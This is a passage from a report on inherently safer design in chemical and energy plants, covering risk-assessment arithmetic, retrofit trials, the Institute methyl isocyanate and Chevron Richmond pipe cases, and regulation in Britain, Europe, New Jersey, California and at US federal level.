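Firms can't correct these calculations from experience, because the accidents are so rare. Ashford and Zwetsloot compare them with pollution. A firm that reduces its emissions can measure the improvement and will pay less to treat its waste, while one that makes a rare explosion impossible sees no change from one year to the next. A firm that keeps the hazard may learn that this was a mistake, but only after an accident.

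As the last row of the table shows, a plant that averages one accident in a thousand years has a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one. For a plant a thousand times safer, the chance is nearly 100%. Thirty accident-free years therefore give managers almost no evidence about which kind of plant they are running. Records from a whole industry would be more useful, since 100 plants of the less safe kind would have about three accidents in that time.

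Injury rates also fail to show when a hazard has been removed. Edwards says that companies judge their safety mainly by audits and by figures such as the rate of lost-time accidents (injuries that keep someone off work). Preventing falls on the stairs can lower that rate, but removing a large tank of toxic gas that has never leaked does not change it, so a manager judged on injuries has more reason to improve the stairs than to remove the tank.

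Near misses provide some information about risks left out of the calculation. An alarm that fails during a test, for example, might reveal neglect. Hendershot recommends that designers treat any small event that warns of a worse one as a reason to re-examine the design, and ask first whether they can eliminate the hazard completely. But a company that removed the hazard at the concept stage will have no near misses to show that the decision was right.

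### What risk assessment gets right

Mansfield and colleagues defend quantitative risk assessment as a useful way to assess inherent safety and find where designers can reduce risk at source. They found that pipe fittings and small connections tend to account for most of the calculated leak frequency, so an analyst can show directly that a simpler plant with fewer fittings is safer. They add that the analysis brings these benefits only if a company does it early, when it can still make major changes.

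Risk assessment also helps stop companies from moving a risk instead of reducing it. Mansfield and colleagues report that some firms cut their stocks where they received or dispatched materials, which increased the risk from transport and transfer. Drums, like the chlorine cylinders, are safer for neighbours but worse for workers. If a site replaces bulk storage with drums, HSE expects the company to subtract the workers' added risk from the benefit.

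Dalzell and Willing similarly prefer a plant with a larger inventory that is fundamentally less likely to leak to one with smaller vessels but more instruments, rotating machines and places where it could leak. Less than 500 kg of hydrocarbons can cause a major explosion, so a reduced inventory may still be enough for a disaster.

Whether moving a risk is worthwhile can depend on the same doubtful number. Suppose the company in the example could avoid the toxic gas only by bringing in another material in 200 extra lorry loads a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The lorries would cause 0.0002 expected deaths a year. If the layers fail independently, the gas causes 0.0001, so the change would increase the risk. If all the layers are out of action 1% of the time, the gas causes 0.1, so the change would remove far more risk than it adds. The analyst should still make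 the comparison, but show both results.

### Ways to give credit

HSE's guidance already contains one remedy, which is to evaluate every option for controlling a hazard against the same baseline. In the example, the natural baseline at the concept stage is a plant with neither the layers nor the new route. Both options then prevent about £600 million of harm, so the company can choose between them on cost, and the new route is £500,000 cheaper.

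That comparison needs realistic costs. Edwards wants estimators to use figures suited to inherently safer plants, and he and his later colleagues call for counting costs over a facility's whole life. *A Simplified Method for the Economical Evaluation of Safety-Related Modifications* (2024) applies economic evaluation to plants that are already running, on the grounds that managers are likely to reject options that lack a strong financial case unless the law requires them. In the example, the layers cost £1 million to install and the new route costs £2 million, so counting maintenance changes the decision at the concept stage, but it does not change the decision after construction.

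Another approach is to credit inherent safety within the usual arithmetic. Hendershot points out that an inherently safer design can make the initiating event less frequent, and Ade, Liu and Mannan (2017), in *Studying the relationship between inherently safer design and equipment reliability*, likewise argue that it can affect an accident's likelihood as well as its consequences. Suppose a simpler cooling system fails once in 100 years instead of once in ten. The company could then omit the operators' alarm and still calculate one accident in a million years, the same as for the original design. But if all the protective layers behind the cooling system are out of action at once for 1% of the time, the simpler design has an accident once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000. The usual arithmetic would count the money saved on the alarm but not this tenfold advantage.

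Other proposals measure the hazard separately from the protection. In 2004 Edwards suggested a "proximity measure" of how close a site is to a major accident, though he admitted that it would be hard to develop and that, with luck, there would be no real accidents to check it against. By 2015 he and his colleagues at Granherne were working on estimates of the worst possible loss of life for each design concept. In the example, the new route reduces that figure from 100 to zero, however many layers of protection the old route has. They also planned to combine the estimate with the likelihood of an accident and the life of the installation, which would give the 0.003 expected deaths again. Managers would need to see both the worst possible loss of life and the expected deaths.

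Granherne has also tried scoring concepts in a workshop. The team gives each aspect of a design 1 to 5 points for inherent safety, then multiplies by 5 if the aspect has both high impact and high frequency, by 3 if it has only one, and by 1 if it has neither. In the example, the toxic gas has a high impact but a low frequency, so its multiplier is 3. If the team gave the old route 1 point and the new route 5, the weighted scores would be 3 and 15, a clear difference that doesn't depend on the layers. But a frequent minor injury would get the same multiplier as a rare disaster. Edwards and colleagues call the scores coarse and somewhat subjective, and warn against ranking concepts on small differences.

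Stephens and Round tested a simpler rule at the engineering firm Amec Foster Wheeler, in an early design project for an oil and gas facility. If engineers chose the inherently safest option, it counted as ALARP and needed no further assessment. If they chose another option, they had to check it against good practice and, if necessary, justify their choice.

One decision was which fluid would carry waste heat from power generation to the process. The candidates included steam, pressurised water, oils and glycols, which differ in pressure, toxicity, corrosion and flammability. A conventional risk assessment would have needed a process design with the fluid already chosen, and the greater danger of fire and explosion from the oil and gas might have hidden these differences. Under the new rule, the engineers considered the differences when they chose the fluid.

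The design engineers themselves raised about 70% of the safety-related decisions in the project, and only 11% of the decisions needed a detailed assessment. The team adopted the inherently safest option whenever it could identify one, but in many cases it couldn't. Stephens and Round compared the project with two others using more traditional methods and found that this project adopted more inherently safer features. The comparison is weak evidence for the rule, because the other two projects were further along in design, when fewer such choices remained.

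Under the rule, anyone who preferred the toxic gas in the worked example would have to explain why at the concept stage, and nobody would have to show that the new route was worth £2 million. The rule sets no threshold for how much extra cost would justify keeping the gas, so a determined project manager could still reject the new route.

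## Case studies of existing plants

Switching to a safer chemical route is the most expensive kind of retrofit, and by the usual calculations, a company that has already paid for its protection layers gains almost nothing from it. But companies can also make many smaller changes. In four European trials, researchers and staff found safer options, most of which they expected to pay for themselves within two years. At two American sites, however, the owners kept a hazard for years after their own staff had identified ways to reduce it, and the cost of new equipment explains only part of that delay.

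### Four trials in the Netherlands and Greece

In a project for the European Commission, Ashford and Zwetsloot tested whether manufacturers would adopt inherently safer technology if someone helped them look for it. They had to work hard to persuade companies to take part. Three agreed, and one of them, the Greek food company ELAIS, provided two of the four trials.

| Trial | State of the plant | Who looked for options | Result when the project ended |
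|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogovens, Netherlands: recovery of hydrochloric acid at a steelworks | Running | Staff workshops with consultants | Adopted all serious options in principle |
| DSM, Netherlands: logistics department of a hydrocarbon unit | Running | Staff workshops with consultants | Adopted many options in principle |
| ELAIS, Greece: edible oil works in Athens | Running | Outside consultants | Undecided |
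| ELAIS, Greece: new edible oil refinery | In design | Outside consultants | Undecided |

An ordinary hazard assessment examines the technology a firm already has. Ashford and Zwetsloot added two analyses. The first, an "inherent safety opportunity audit", identifies where safer technology would help most. A project team reviews the plant's materials, process steps, accidents, near misses and equipment failures, and picks out the operations that cause the most trouble.

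In the second, a "technology options analysis", the team looks for specific replacements. It asks what each material and piece of equipment is for, brainstorms, and consults databases, suppliers, academics and other firms. It then combines the promising ideas into two or three consistent sets of changes, roughly estimates the cost and safety of each, and takes a recommendation to management.

All four trials produced inherently safer options. The large majority had a payback time of less than one or two years, even in the plants already running. (A change that costs £50,000 and saves £100,000 a year has a payback time of six months.) At Hoogovens, the team put nine proposals through the company's standard calculation, and to everyone's surprise all nine would pay for themselves within a year.

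Most of the expected savings came from fewer breakdowns, and hardly any from avoiding accidents. Staff would spend less time finding and fixing faults, the plant would run for more hours, and the company would buy fewer replacement parts. These results don't necessarily contradict Edwards's view that few maintenance savings repay an investment within a year. He was mainly thinking of new kinds of plant, whereas the Dutch teams were making modest changes to troublesome equipment.

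The payback times are forecasts based on rough proposals, and Ashford and Zwetsloot don't report what the firms eventually saved. They describe the options in a separate project report, so readers can't tell from the article how much hazard any option would remove.

The firms had volunteered, which probably made the results look better. Both Dutch companies joined because they had recurring safety and operating problems that they had already tried to solve, sometimes several times. A plant that keeps breaking down has more to gain from simpler or more robust equipment than one that runs smoothly, so other firms would probably find fewer options with such short payback times.

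### Bolder options or more adoption

The Greek consultants searched the literature and other sources without involving the company's staff. They found the more fundamental options, and ELAIS thought highly of these. But the company had not decided which to carry out by the time the project ended, and some departments resisted.

The Dutch consultants brought together people from different departments to work out the options in workshops. The options were less dramatic, and many were ordinary added-on protection, but management at both companies approved action plans and had begun to carry them out. Hoogovens staff also started using the same techniques on other environmental and quality problems.

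Ashford and Zwetsloot say the difference arose mainly because people are more willing to carry out ideas they helped develop. They also suggest that inherent safety suits a mixed group because everyone has a stake in how the main process works, while an extra alarm may interest only the maintenance department.

That is plausible, but the two approaches differed in other ways too. ELAIS had asked for an expert opinion on its technology, while the Dutch companies wanted to solve a problem. Modest options are also easier to adopt, whoever proposes them. Both Greek trials took place at one company, so its slow decisions affected both results. A fairer test would be to give the experts' boldest options to a staff workshop and count how many the staff kept.

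The trials provide even less evidence about timing. Ashford and Zwetsloot list an early stage of design among the conditions that favour adoption, but the only trial at that stage was the new ELAIS refinery, where the company was still undecided. They may still be right that fundamental changes belong in new plants. They expect existing plants to accept only different inputs and minor process changes.

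A maker of metal screws illustrates why some steps are harder to change than others. The firm casts the screws, electroplates them and cleans them with a toxic, flammable solvent. It could replace the solvent fairly easily. New plating technology would be riskier because it might alter the look of the screws. The firm would be most reluctant to replace the casting process, its core technology, even if a safer one were available.

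### Workshops before construction and reviews afterwards

Granherne's workshops combine elements of the Greek and Dutch approaches, because a facilitator who knows inherently safer design leads a discussion among the project's own engineers and representatives of the future operators. According to Edwards and colleagues, safety staff talk to the designers beforehand and list the design's existing safer features on a worksheet. The facilitator then tells the group that its job is to record those features and think of more, and that nobody has to redesign anything during the workshop.

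The most important documents for the workshop are the plant layout and a list of how many people will be in each area. Designers of an oil platform can't remove the oil and gas, so separating people from them matters a great deal. On Piper Alpha, the living quarters stood on the production platform, above the fire. Edwards and colleagues think most of the victims would have survived if the quarters had been on a separate platform connected by a bridge. An owner could hardly make that change after construction, so Granherne holds the workshop while engineers can still alter the basic design. Edwards and colleagues report significant benefits for the projects that used these methods, although they are describing their own company's work.

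The case for reviewing plants that are already running comes from an article by consultants at AcuTech, which AIChE published in 2023. They admit that the task can look monumental to the people who keep an old plant going, and advise them to take one step at a time. One good occasion is the periodic update of a plant's hazard analysis. Their examples include:

- *Relief valves*: after maintenance, one plant found that workers had installed important relief valves backwards, because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. It changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only one way round.
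- *Offices and control room*: a refinery moved its control building and offices to a remote location and bought land around the site as a buffer.
- *Sampling*: after leaks from the valves of a sampling station, one plant installed a closed loop, so that operators handled the valves less.
- *Heating*: engineers can choose a heating medium that is too cool to overpressurise a distillation tower if the cooling fails. A similar limit on steam temperature would have prevented the runaway at Seveso.

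The consultants also recommend replacing carbon steel pipes with a more corrosion-resistant alloy. The new pipes cost more to install, but they don't need painting and may cost less over their working life.

Most of these changes don't change the main chemistry, and some move a hazard elsewhere. A waterworks that switches from chlorine to bleach no longer has to store chlorine gas, but the bleach manufacturer may need more of it. The consultants define inherently safer design broadly enough to include blast walls and a soundproof shed for operators, which Kletz would have called added-on protection. They also chose success stories, so the article doesn't show how often such a review finds nothing worth doing.

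### Methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia

Union Carbide, the company behind the Bhopal plant, also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a National Research Council study for the US Chemical Safety Board, gives the fullest history of the site.

From 1961 to 1977, Union Carbide made the insecticide carbaryl at Institute by the chloroformate route, which avoids methyl isocyanate and which writers on Bhopal often recommend as the alternative. It switched to methyl isocyanate in 1978 because the old process was corrosive and produced a lot of waste, at a time when new laws were increasing the pressure to reduce pollution. The yield also rose from 86% to 92%. The switch introduced the hazard of methyl isocyanate, but the committee thought it might even have reduced the overall risk, depending on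 how much harm the pollution was doing.

After the Bhopal disaster in December 1984, Union Carbide closed the Institute unit for several months, installed $5 million worth of safety equipment and restarted it. It also stopped shipping methyl isocyanate to American customers. DuPont developed a process at its Texas plant that made methyl isocyanate as a gas and used it almost immediately, so that only a few pounds were present at any time. FMC moved production of one pesticide to Institute, next to the supply. DuPont needed a new source in any case, while Union Carbide still had a working plant.

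The next owner, Rhône-Poulenc, came closest to changing the process. Between 1989 and 1991 it studied a method from the European company Enichem, in which each of four pesticide units would heat an intermediate to release methyl isocyanate gas as needed. Rhône-Poulenc designed the new plant in 1991 but never built it. The design would have reduced the methyl isocyanate on site to a total of a few hundred pounds, but an accident could have happened in four places instead of one, and the company decided that the complications outweighed the benefit. It later spent $50 million improving the existing process.

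The site needed a large stock of methyl isocyanate because its units ran on different schedules. The methyl isocyanate unit worked best when it ran continuously, but farmers bought some of the pesticides only in certain seasons, one unit worked in batches, and the carbaryl reactor stopped for three days after every twelve days so workers could clear out solids. The stock peaked at 1 million pounds (about 450 tonnes). By 2008 the maximum was 200,000 pounds (91 tonnes), still more than twice as much as the Bhopal plant had stored.

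A smaller stock would have meant stopping and restarting the units more often, and accidents are most likely during shutdowns and restarts. On 28 August 2008, Bayer, which by then owned the site, was restarting the unit that made the pesticide methomyl after installing a new control system. Operators bypassed safety devices that would have kept methomyl out of a vessel until the vessel held enough warm solvent. The vessel exploded and killed two employees.

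Debris from the explosion struck the shield around a tank that normally held up to 17 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical not involved in the explosion. The tank survived, but the Chemical Safety Board found that debris on a different path could have damaged a vent pipe and released methyl isocyanate gas. The monitors that should have detected such a leak had been out of order since May.

In 2009 Bayer announced a $25 million programme to put all the remaining storage underground and cut the maximum stock by 80%, to 18 tonnes. This was a big improvement, but 18 tonnes was still almost half of what Bhopal had stored. The committee found no analysis showing why this was the right amount, given the risks of more frequent restarts.

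Bayer also reconsidered how it made methyl isocyanate after a congressional committee asked for an investigation of the alternatives. The company identified 29 routes and examined four closely. The National Research Council published the operating costs only as "high" or "low" to protect confidential information.

| Way of making methyl isocyanate | Operating cost per unit | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
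| Existing process, from methylamine and phosgene | Low | Highly toxic phosgene; large liquid stock |
| DuPont's process, from methylformamide | Low | More impurities; frequent shutdowns to change the catalyst; competitors controlled the raw material |
| Cyanate process, from sodium cyanate and dimethyl sulphate | High | Very toxic raw material; a lot of waste; many batch reactors |
| Bayer's former German process, from diphenyl carbonate and dimethylurea | High | Toxic phenol; no ready American supply of dimethylurea; lost expertise |
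| Enichem's process, from diphenyl carbonate and methylamine | High | Toxic phenol; never run at even 5% of Institute's scale |

Operating costs alone would not have ruled out DuPont's process. But all four alternatives, unlike the existing process, needed new equipment, more research and a new registration from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA has to approve a pesticide again if the way it is made changes substantially, because the impurities may be different. Bayer expected this approval to take two to three years. Without the product, farmers would have to use something else for at least one growing season, and some might not switch back.

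Purity mattered most for aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide that Bayer sold as coated granules. Impure methyl isocyanate could make the granules clump or produce dangerous dust. Because the aldicarb unit worked in batches, the site would have needed some storage even with DuPont's process.

These were serious objections, but Bayer's comparison was incomplete. It left out how much methyl isocyanate the site would have to store for each process and how likely a release into the neighbourhood would be, which were the reasons for considering alternatives. The committee could not fill in the capital costs either, because fully analysing one alternative typically costs millions of dollars.

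Bayer gave up methyl isocyanate at Institute in 2011, 26 years after Bhopal, because the pesticides made from it were being withdrawn. The EPA banned carbofuran in 2009, and Bayer agreed in 2010 to phase out aldicarb. In early 2011 Bayer still planned to restart production for about a year. Residents sued, and a court halted the restart. In March the company abandoned the plan because it would miss the growing season.

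The National Research Council pointed out that most of the owners' safety decisions had added protection to the existing process. The owners spent about $80 million in three rounds after 1984, including on some reductions in stock. Nobody has published what a new process would have cost, so it is impossible to say whether the same money could have paid for one. The committee accepted that keeping the old process may have been the best decision for the company.

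### The corroding pipe at Richmond, California

Chevron's refinery at Richmond had a much simpler problem. In 1976 the company installed carbon steel pipes to carry hot oil from a distillation tower. Sulphur compounds in hot oil corrode carbon steel, especially if the steel contains little silicon, and other alloys resist them better. The following account comes from CSB (2013), the Chemical Safety Board's summary of its draft report on the resulting fire.

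In 2002 this kind of corrosion caused a major failure at Chevron's refinery in Salt Lake City. Chevron then inspected the same kind of pipe at Richmond more closely and found one section thinning unusually fast. Staff recommended replacing that section, but Chevron neither replaced it nor inspected it again. Between 2002 and 2011, employees who understood the corrosion made at least six recommendations to inspect the pipe more thoroughly or use a better metal.

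Chevron's last good opportunity to upgrade the pipe was a maintenance shutdown in 2011, when inspectors found serious thinning at some points. Chevron replaced several sections but left the critical one in place because the shutdown's managers decided that the measurements did not justify a better metal. Those measurements came from the pipe's elbows, which corrode more slowly than its straight sections.

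On 6 August 2012 workers noticed oil dripping from a pipe at a Chevron plant. Chevron's procedure was to shut down the unit before looking for the cause, but managers kept it running while firefighters pulled off the insulation to find the leak. By then the metal was less than a millimetre thick. The pipe tore open, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 people, who had to feel their way out. The cloud caught fire two minutes later. All 19 survived, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

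Using a better alloy would have been a local substitution in the equipment, not a change to the process, because the pipe would still have carried the same hot, flammable oil. Chevron could have made the substitution at any major shutdown, and the cost of the pipe was probably not the main obstacle, since the company was already replacing sections next to it. A bigger obstacle was that managers kept the existing metal unless someone could show it was unsafe, and the available measurements came from the wrong places. Under a rule like the one Stephens and Round tested, they would have had to justify keeping the carbon steel.

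Chevron's own policy called for inherently safer technology in designs and upgrades, but the CSB found no thorough, documented analysis of such options for the pipe. Local ordinances encouraged these options but didn't require them, and regulators tightened the rules after the fire. When Chevron rebuilt the unit, it chose 9-Chrome, an alloy that resists corrosion better than carbon steel but not as well as stainless steel. In 2001, Chevron had installed stainless steel in a nearly identical unit at El Segundo, California, because it considered stainless steel the safest material.

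Investigators knew which section had failed when they reviewed the old recommendations. Refinery staff write a great many recommendations, and the investigators' summary doesn't give the number of others that Chevron rejected without an accident. Six warnings about one pipe might have stood out less among hundreds of others than they do in hindsight. This doesn't fully excuse Chevron, which had measured the rapid thinning in 2002 and could have measured the straight sections in 2011.

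The Institute case has a similar selection problem. The National Research Council studied the site because of an explosion, and a company that quietly replaces a toxic intermediate is unlikely to be studied at such length. Accident cases are therefore useful for understanding how companies miss an opportunity, but not for estimating how often they do.

### Four kinds of lock-in

At Institute, the most obvious obstacle was sunk capital, the money already spent on a working plant. The National Research Council wrote that "steel in the ground" is a powerful motivator. An owner also has to worry that a new process may not work as well as expected.

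This obstacle should shrink as equipment wears out, but by then the product may be old too. In 2010 Bayer's pesticides had only a few years of sales left, too few to repay the cost of a new process. Ashford and Zwetsloot similarly expected some firms to put off safety investments in plants near the end of their lives.

Customers can keep a company tied to a process even when it has to buy new equipment. The contract manufacturer that rebuilt its chlorine tank after a fire had to pay for a new supply anyway, but it was in a hurry to resume deliveries. An accident can thus remove the objection to replacing working equipment while increasing the pressure to restart quickly, since the company loses sales every day it is closed. A company with a safer design already on file, as Mansfield and Cassidy's "plant after next" suggestion implies, would have had a better chance of using it.

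Customers may also depend on a product's particular properties, as farmers did with aldicarb granules. The National Research Council therefore advises companies to look for inherently safer processes before customers commit to a product with those properties.

Regulatory approvals make even a cheap change slow, for drugs as well as pesticides. Regulators have good reason to review a new process, because it can leave new impurities in a product that people swallow or spray on crops. But the delay favours whichever process a company used first, even if it is more dangerous for workers and neighbours. A manufacturer can avoid this only by choosing a safer process before it applies for approval, or by running the old process while it waits, which few sites have the space to do. Losing an approval can also remove a hazard, as it did at Institute, where the loss of two pesticide registrations did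 more to end the use of methyl isocyanate than any of the safety reviews.

Habit is the most likely reason a company fails to make a change that is cheap, needs no approval and doesn't affect customers. It probably explains why Hoogovens had never put together the nine proposals, all of which could apparently have saved it money. At Institute, Bayer said that inherent safety was an integral part of its safety system, but the committee found that it depended on the knowledge of whoever led each hazard analysis. Citing Kletz's work, the committee warned that organisations rarely retain such knowledge for more than about ten years, because the people who have it leave. It recommended making inherent safety assessments a formal part of the company's safety system, training and audits.

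Habit is also the easiest explanation to overuse, because outsiders tend to infer it when they can't find another reason for a decision. Managers may have had a good reason that they never wrote down. The records Bayer gave the committee about the alternatives at Institute ranged from detailed typed analyses to undated, unsigned handwritten notes.

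## What happened where regulators required the analysis

In the 2002 survey, the reason respondents gave most often for not using inherently safer design was that no regulation required it. Some regulators do require companies to look for safer alternatives, so their experience helps test that explanation. New Jersey has the best records. In each of two rounds of reviews there, between 40 and 50% of plants adopted new measures. However, most of the examples the state gives are added-on protection, and only two plants stopped using a hazardous substance.

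### What the rules require, and when

A regulator can require companies to consider alternatives, justify rejecting them, or adopt them where feasible. If the duty begins only once a plant is running, it comes too late to influence the original choice of route.

| Rule | What a company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore rules (1992) | Show that it has reduced major risks as far as is reasonably practicable | Before the design is complete, and again before operation |
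| EU Seveso rules | Take on more duties as its inventory passes fixed limits | New and existing sites |
| New Jersey (2008) | Look for alternatives and report which are feasible; adoption is optional | Existing plants, at least every five years |
| Richmond, California (2014) | Analyse inherently safer options, aiming for ALARP | Existing plants; after an accident, only if investigators recommend a major change |
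| California refineries (2017) | Compare safeguards by type and review how equipment could deteriorate | Existing processes, new ones and major changes |
| US federal rule (2024) | Consider alternatives; some plants must also adopt a safeguard | Refineries and chemical plants, from May 2027 |
| US federal proposal (2026) | Consider alternatives and document them | New processes only |

Some older rules discouraged inherently safer design by requiring specific equipment. The American pressure vessel code long required a relief device on every vessel it covered. A company that built a reactor strong enough to contain any pressure the reaction could produce still had to fit a relief valve, with pipes and treatment equipment for whatever came out. It paid for both kinds of protection, and the valve gave toxic material another way to escape. In the mid-1990s the American Society of Mechanical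 Engineers, which writes the code, began to allow vessels without a relief device if the user documented an analysis showing that the pressure could not exceed the vessel's limit.

### Britain's platforms and Europe's thresholds

Britain's offshore rules come closest to regulating the concept stage. After the Piper Alpha fire, the government required anyone planning a fixed platform to send HSE a safety case early enough for the designers to act on HSE's comments. An owner who wanted to put the living quarters above the process equipment would have to defend that layout while the designers could still change it. In 2005 a shorter design notification replaced the full safety case at this stage.

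Even with early submission, specialists could still be assessing risks when most of the design was settled, as Dalzell and Willing found at BP Amoco after the 1992 rules. There seems to be no published count of the design changes these rules produced. The absence of another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in British waters is weak evidence that the rules made designs safer, because such disasters were rare before 1992 too, and the rules also changed how companies managed platforms and prepared for emergencies.

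The European Union's Seveso rules, named after the 1976 accident, set a site's duties by how much of a hazardous substance it holds. AIChE lists them among the regulations that encourage inherently safer design. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine has to notify the authorities and adopt an accident prevention policy, and one with 25 tonnes also has to write a full safety report. This gives companies a reason to hold less, but only near a limit. A company that cuts its stock from 26 tonnes to 24 no longer has to write the safety report, although a leak could be almost as bad as before. One that cuts its stock from 200 tonnes to 100 removes far more of the hazard but still has to write the report. A smaller stock may also need more frequent deliveries, and the rules don't cover transport outside the site.

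### New Jersey's reviews

New Jersey's reviews began as a precaution against terrorism. In 2005 a state security task force told chemical plants to review inherently safer technology. In 2008 the state's Department of Environmental Protection extended this requirement to every site covered by the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, including waterworks, refineries, power stations and food plants with ammonia refrigeration. Each site must identify alternatives, decide whether they are feasible and report to the state, but it doesn't have to adopt any of them.

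The campaign group PEER criticised the rule for leaving adoption voluntary. According to Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008), industry groups said the rule merely formalised reviews companies already did. The head of the department, Lisa Jackson, predicted a "tremendous impact" because companies would have to explain their decisions.

The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection has published results for two rounds, in *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) and *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022). The update covers reports from 2016 to mid-2021. The counts in both include measures that plants had scheduled but not yet carried out.

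| Sector | Plants adopting measures, 2010 | Measures, 2010 | Plants adopting measures, 2022 | Measures, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 18 of 41 | 77 | 16 of 27 | 65 |
| Food | 9 of 14 | 35 | 5 of 16 | 12 |
| Water and wastewater | 7 of 13 | 15 | 2 of 9 | 3 |
| Refineries | 2 of 4 | 6 | 1 of 2 | 5 |
| Power | 1 of 6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Other | 4 of 7 | 9 | 12 of 34 | 32 |
| Total | 41 of 85 (48%) | 143 | 37 of 91 (41%) | 118 |

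(The 2010 summary gives the refineries ten measures in one place and six in another. Only six fits the total.)

Some of the changes in the first round were clearly inherently safer. Two waterworks replaced chlorine with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) and no longer came under the state's programme. A chemical plant stopped storing acetylene in bulk and made it on site instead, and another planned to cut its chlorine stock in the same way. But the state also counted leak detectors, warning labels, a thermal imaging camera and closed-circuit television. In the second round, no plant eliminated a hazardous substance as a direct result of its review. Examples of the changes in that round include more resistant pipe metals and pumps with no seals to leak, but also a foam system triggered by flame detectors, backup power and better alarms.

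The department counts inherent measures and added-on protection together, so nobody can calculate the share of each from its totals. For example, adding a new label and getting rid of chlorine each count as one measure.

The plants mostly rejected alternatives for familiar reasons. One refinery identified two substitutes for the hydrogen fluoride it used to make petrol components but said both were too costly. Several food plants that used ammonia as a refrigerant decided against substitutes that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. Others considered carbon dioxide, but using it would have meant replacing the whole refrigeration system, operating at higher pressures and risking suffocation.

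It is hard to tell how much the duty itself achieved. Some plants would have made improvements anyway, as the industry groups implied, and the state had no comparison group. The share may have fallen in the second round because plants were running out of options, since most had already done at least one review, or because they were making less effort. In the chemical sector the share rose from 44% to 59%, though with fewer plants.

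New Jersey's results also provide little evidence about early design choices. Under *N.J. Admin. Code § 7:31-4.12*, each update must include processes brought on line since the last review, so a process can first be reviewed long after its chemistry was settled. The results are mainly evidence about retrofits, where requiring the analysis seems to produce modest changes and very few substitutions.

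### California after the Chevron fire

California's rules are stricter as written, but their results are harder to find. Contra Costa County has had an industrial safety ordinance since the late 1990s, and the city of Richmond, in the county, has its own. After the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the city and the state changed their rules. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which had recommended changes, assessed the response in a series of documents titled *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

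Richmond's 2014 amendment requires companies to analyze inherently safer systems, with the goal of making risk as low as reasonably practicable. The Board had wanted companies to do this whenever they considered corrective action after a serious incident, but the city requires it only if the investigators recommend a major change. If they recommend replacing a failed pipe with an identical one, the company may not have to consider a better metal. County officials replied that state rules on corrosion and other damage should cover such cases.

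The state rule for refineries took effect in October 2017. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a qualified team must review every process in which equipment can deteriorate and decide whether the materials are suitable and resist the expected damage. Refineries had to finish half of these reviews within three years and the rest within five, and must repeat them at least every five years. Before approving a major change to such a process, they must revisit the existing review and assess any form of damage the change could introduce. At Chevron, a review like this would have made staff question the carbon steel without waiting for measurements to prove the pipe unsafe.

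The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had also asked for refineries to publish a list of the inherently safer systems they had implemented, and for the regulator to review every hazard analysis. California adopted neither proposal. The Board accepted the rule anyway in 2021, partly because the regulator could ask to see the analyses and the public already had some access to safety information. But without the lists, outsiders can't easily count the changes refineries have made.

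Nobody could credit a fall in refinery accidents to the search for safer designs alone, because the same rule also introduced requirements on staffing and fatigue, accident investigation, organisational changes and safety culture.

### The federal requirement

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for comments on requiring inherently safer technology, and in 1996 it decided not to require it. In 2017 it adopted a rule requiring paper mills, refineries and chemical plants to analyse safer alternatives. According to the EPA, most of the rule's provisions never took effect, and in 2019 the agency rescinded the requirement to analyse alternatives.

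It tried again in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), which required a "safer technology and alternatives analysis" from refineries and chemical plants in the strictest tier of its accident prevention programme. Some plants had further duties: those within a mile of another such plant, refineries using hydrogen fluoride, and plants that had had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. The agency later counted 662 plants in this group. Its estimates of the annual costs, in 2022 dollars, are:

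| Duty | Plants affected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Consider safer alternatives | All the refineries and chemical plants covered | $18.5 million |
| Assess whether they are practicable | The 662 plants | $27.0 million |
| Adopt at least one safeguard | The 662 plants | $168.7 million |

These duties account for 83% of the cost of the 2024 rule, which also covered matters such as audits and public information. A plant could meet even the adoption duty without removing a hazard, by installing a passive measure, such as a wall around a tank to contain spills, or an equally protective combination of active and procedural measures.

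Industry groups, including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, challenged the rule in court in May 2024 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Petition for Review*, 2024). In March 2025, after a change of government, the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule. In February 2026 it proposed dropping all three duties for existing plants and, for new processes, keeping only the duty to consider alternatives (EPA, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget's 2026 federal regulatory agenda still lists this as a proposal. If the EPA doesn't finalize it by 10 May 2027, companies will have to comply with the 2024 duties from that date.

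The agency's main economic argument is a break-even calculation. In 2014–2023, accidents at the plants subject to the adoption duty cost an average of $277.6 million a year. To justify its own cost of $168.7 million a year, the duty would have to prevent about 60% of that damage, or about 75% once the cost of the analysis at those plants is included. The EPA says it has no data suggesting reductions that large.

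That is a serious objection, but the calculation leaves out some kinds of damage and spreads the costs over only ten years. If the safeguards lasted 30 years with no further spending, the 60% would fall to about 26%. The true figure would be higher, since equipment needs maintenance and the rule called for another safeguard after each later analysis, but the result clearly depends on the period chosen. A ten-year average is also a poor guide to the risk of a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years.

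### What the accident figures can show

Reportable accidents at plants in the federal programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of plants also fell, by about 7%, so the rate per plant dropped by 41%. The EPA takes this as a sign that most plants already prevent accidents. No federal duty to analyse alternatives was in force for most plants during this period, so such a duty can't have caused the decline. The decline also doesn't show whether the analysis would have prevented any of the remaining accidents.

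The agency also points out that the 662 plants had only 27% of the accidents that affected people, property or the environment off site. But they made up about 6% of all the plants, so they had roughly six times as many of these accidents per plant as the others. The way the group was selected explains part of that difference, since some of the 662 were included because they had had an accident.

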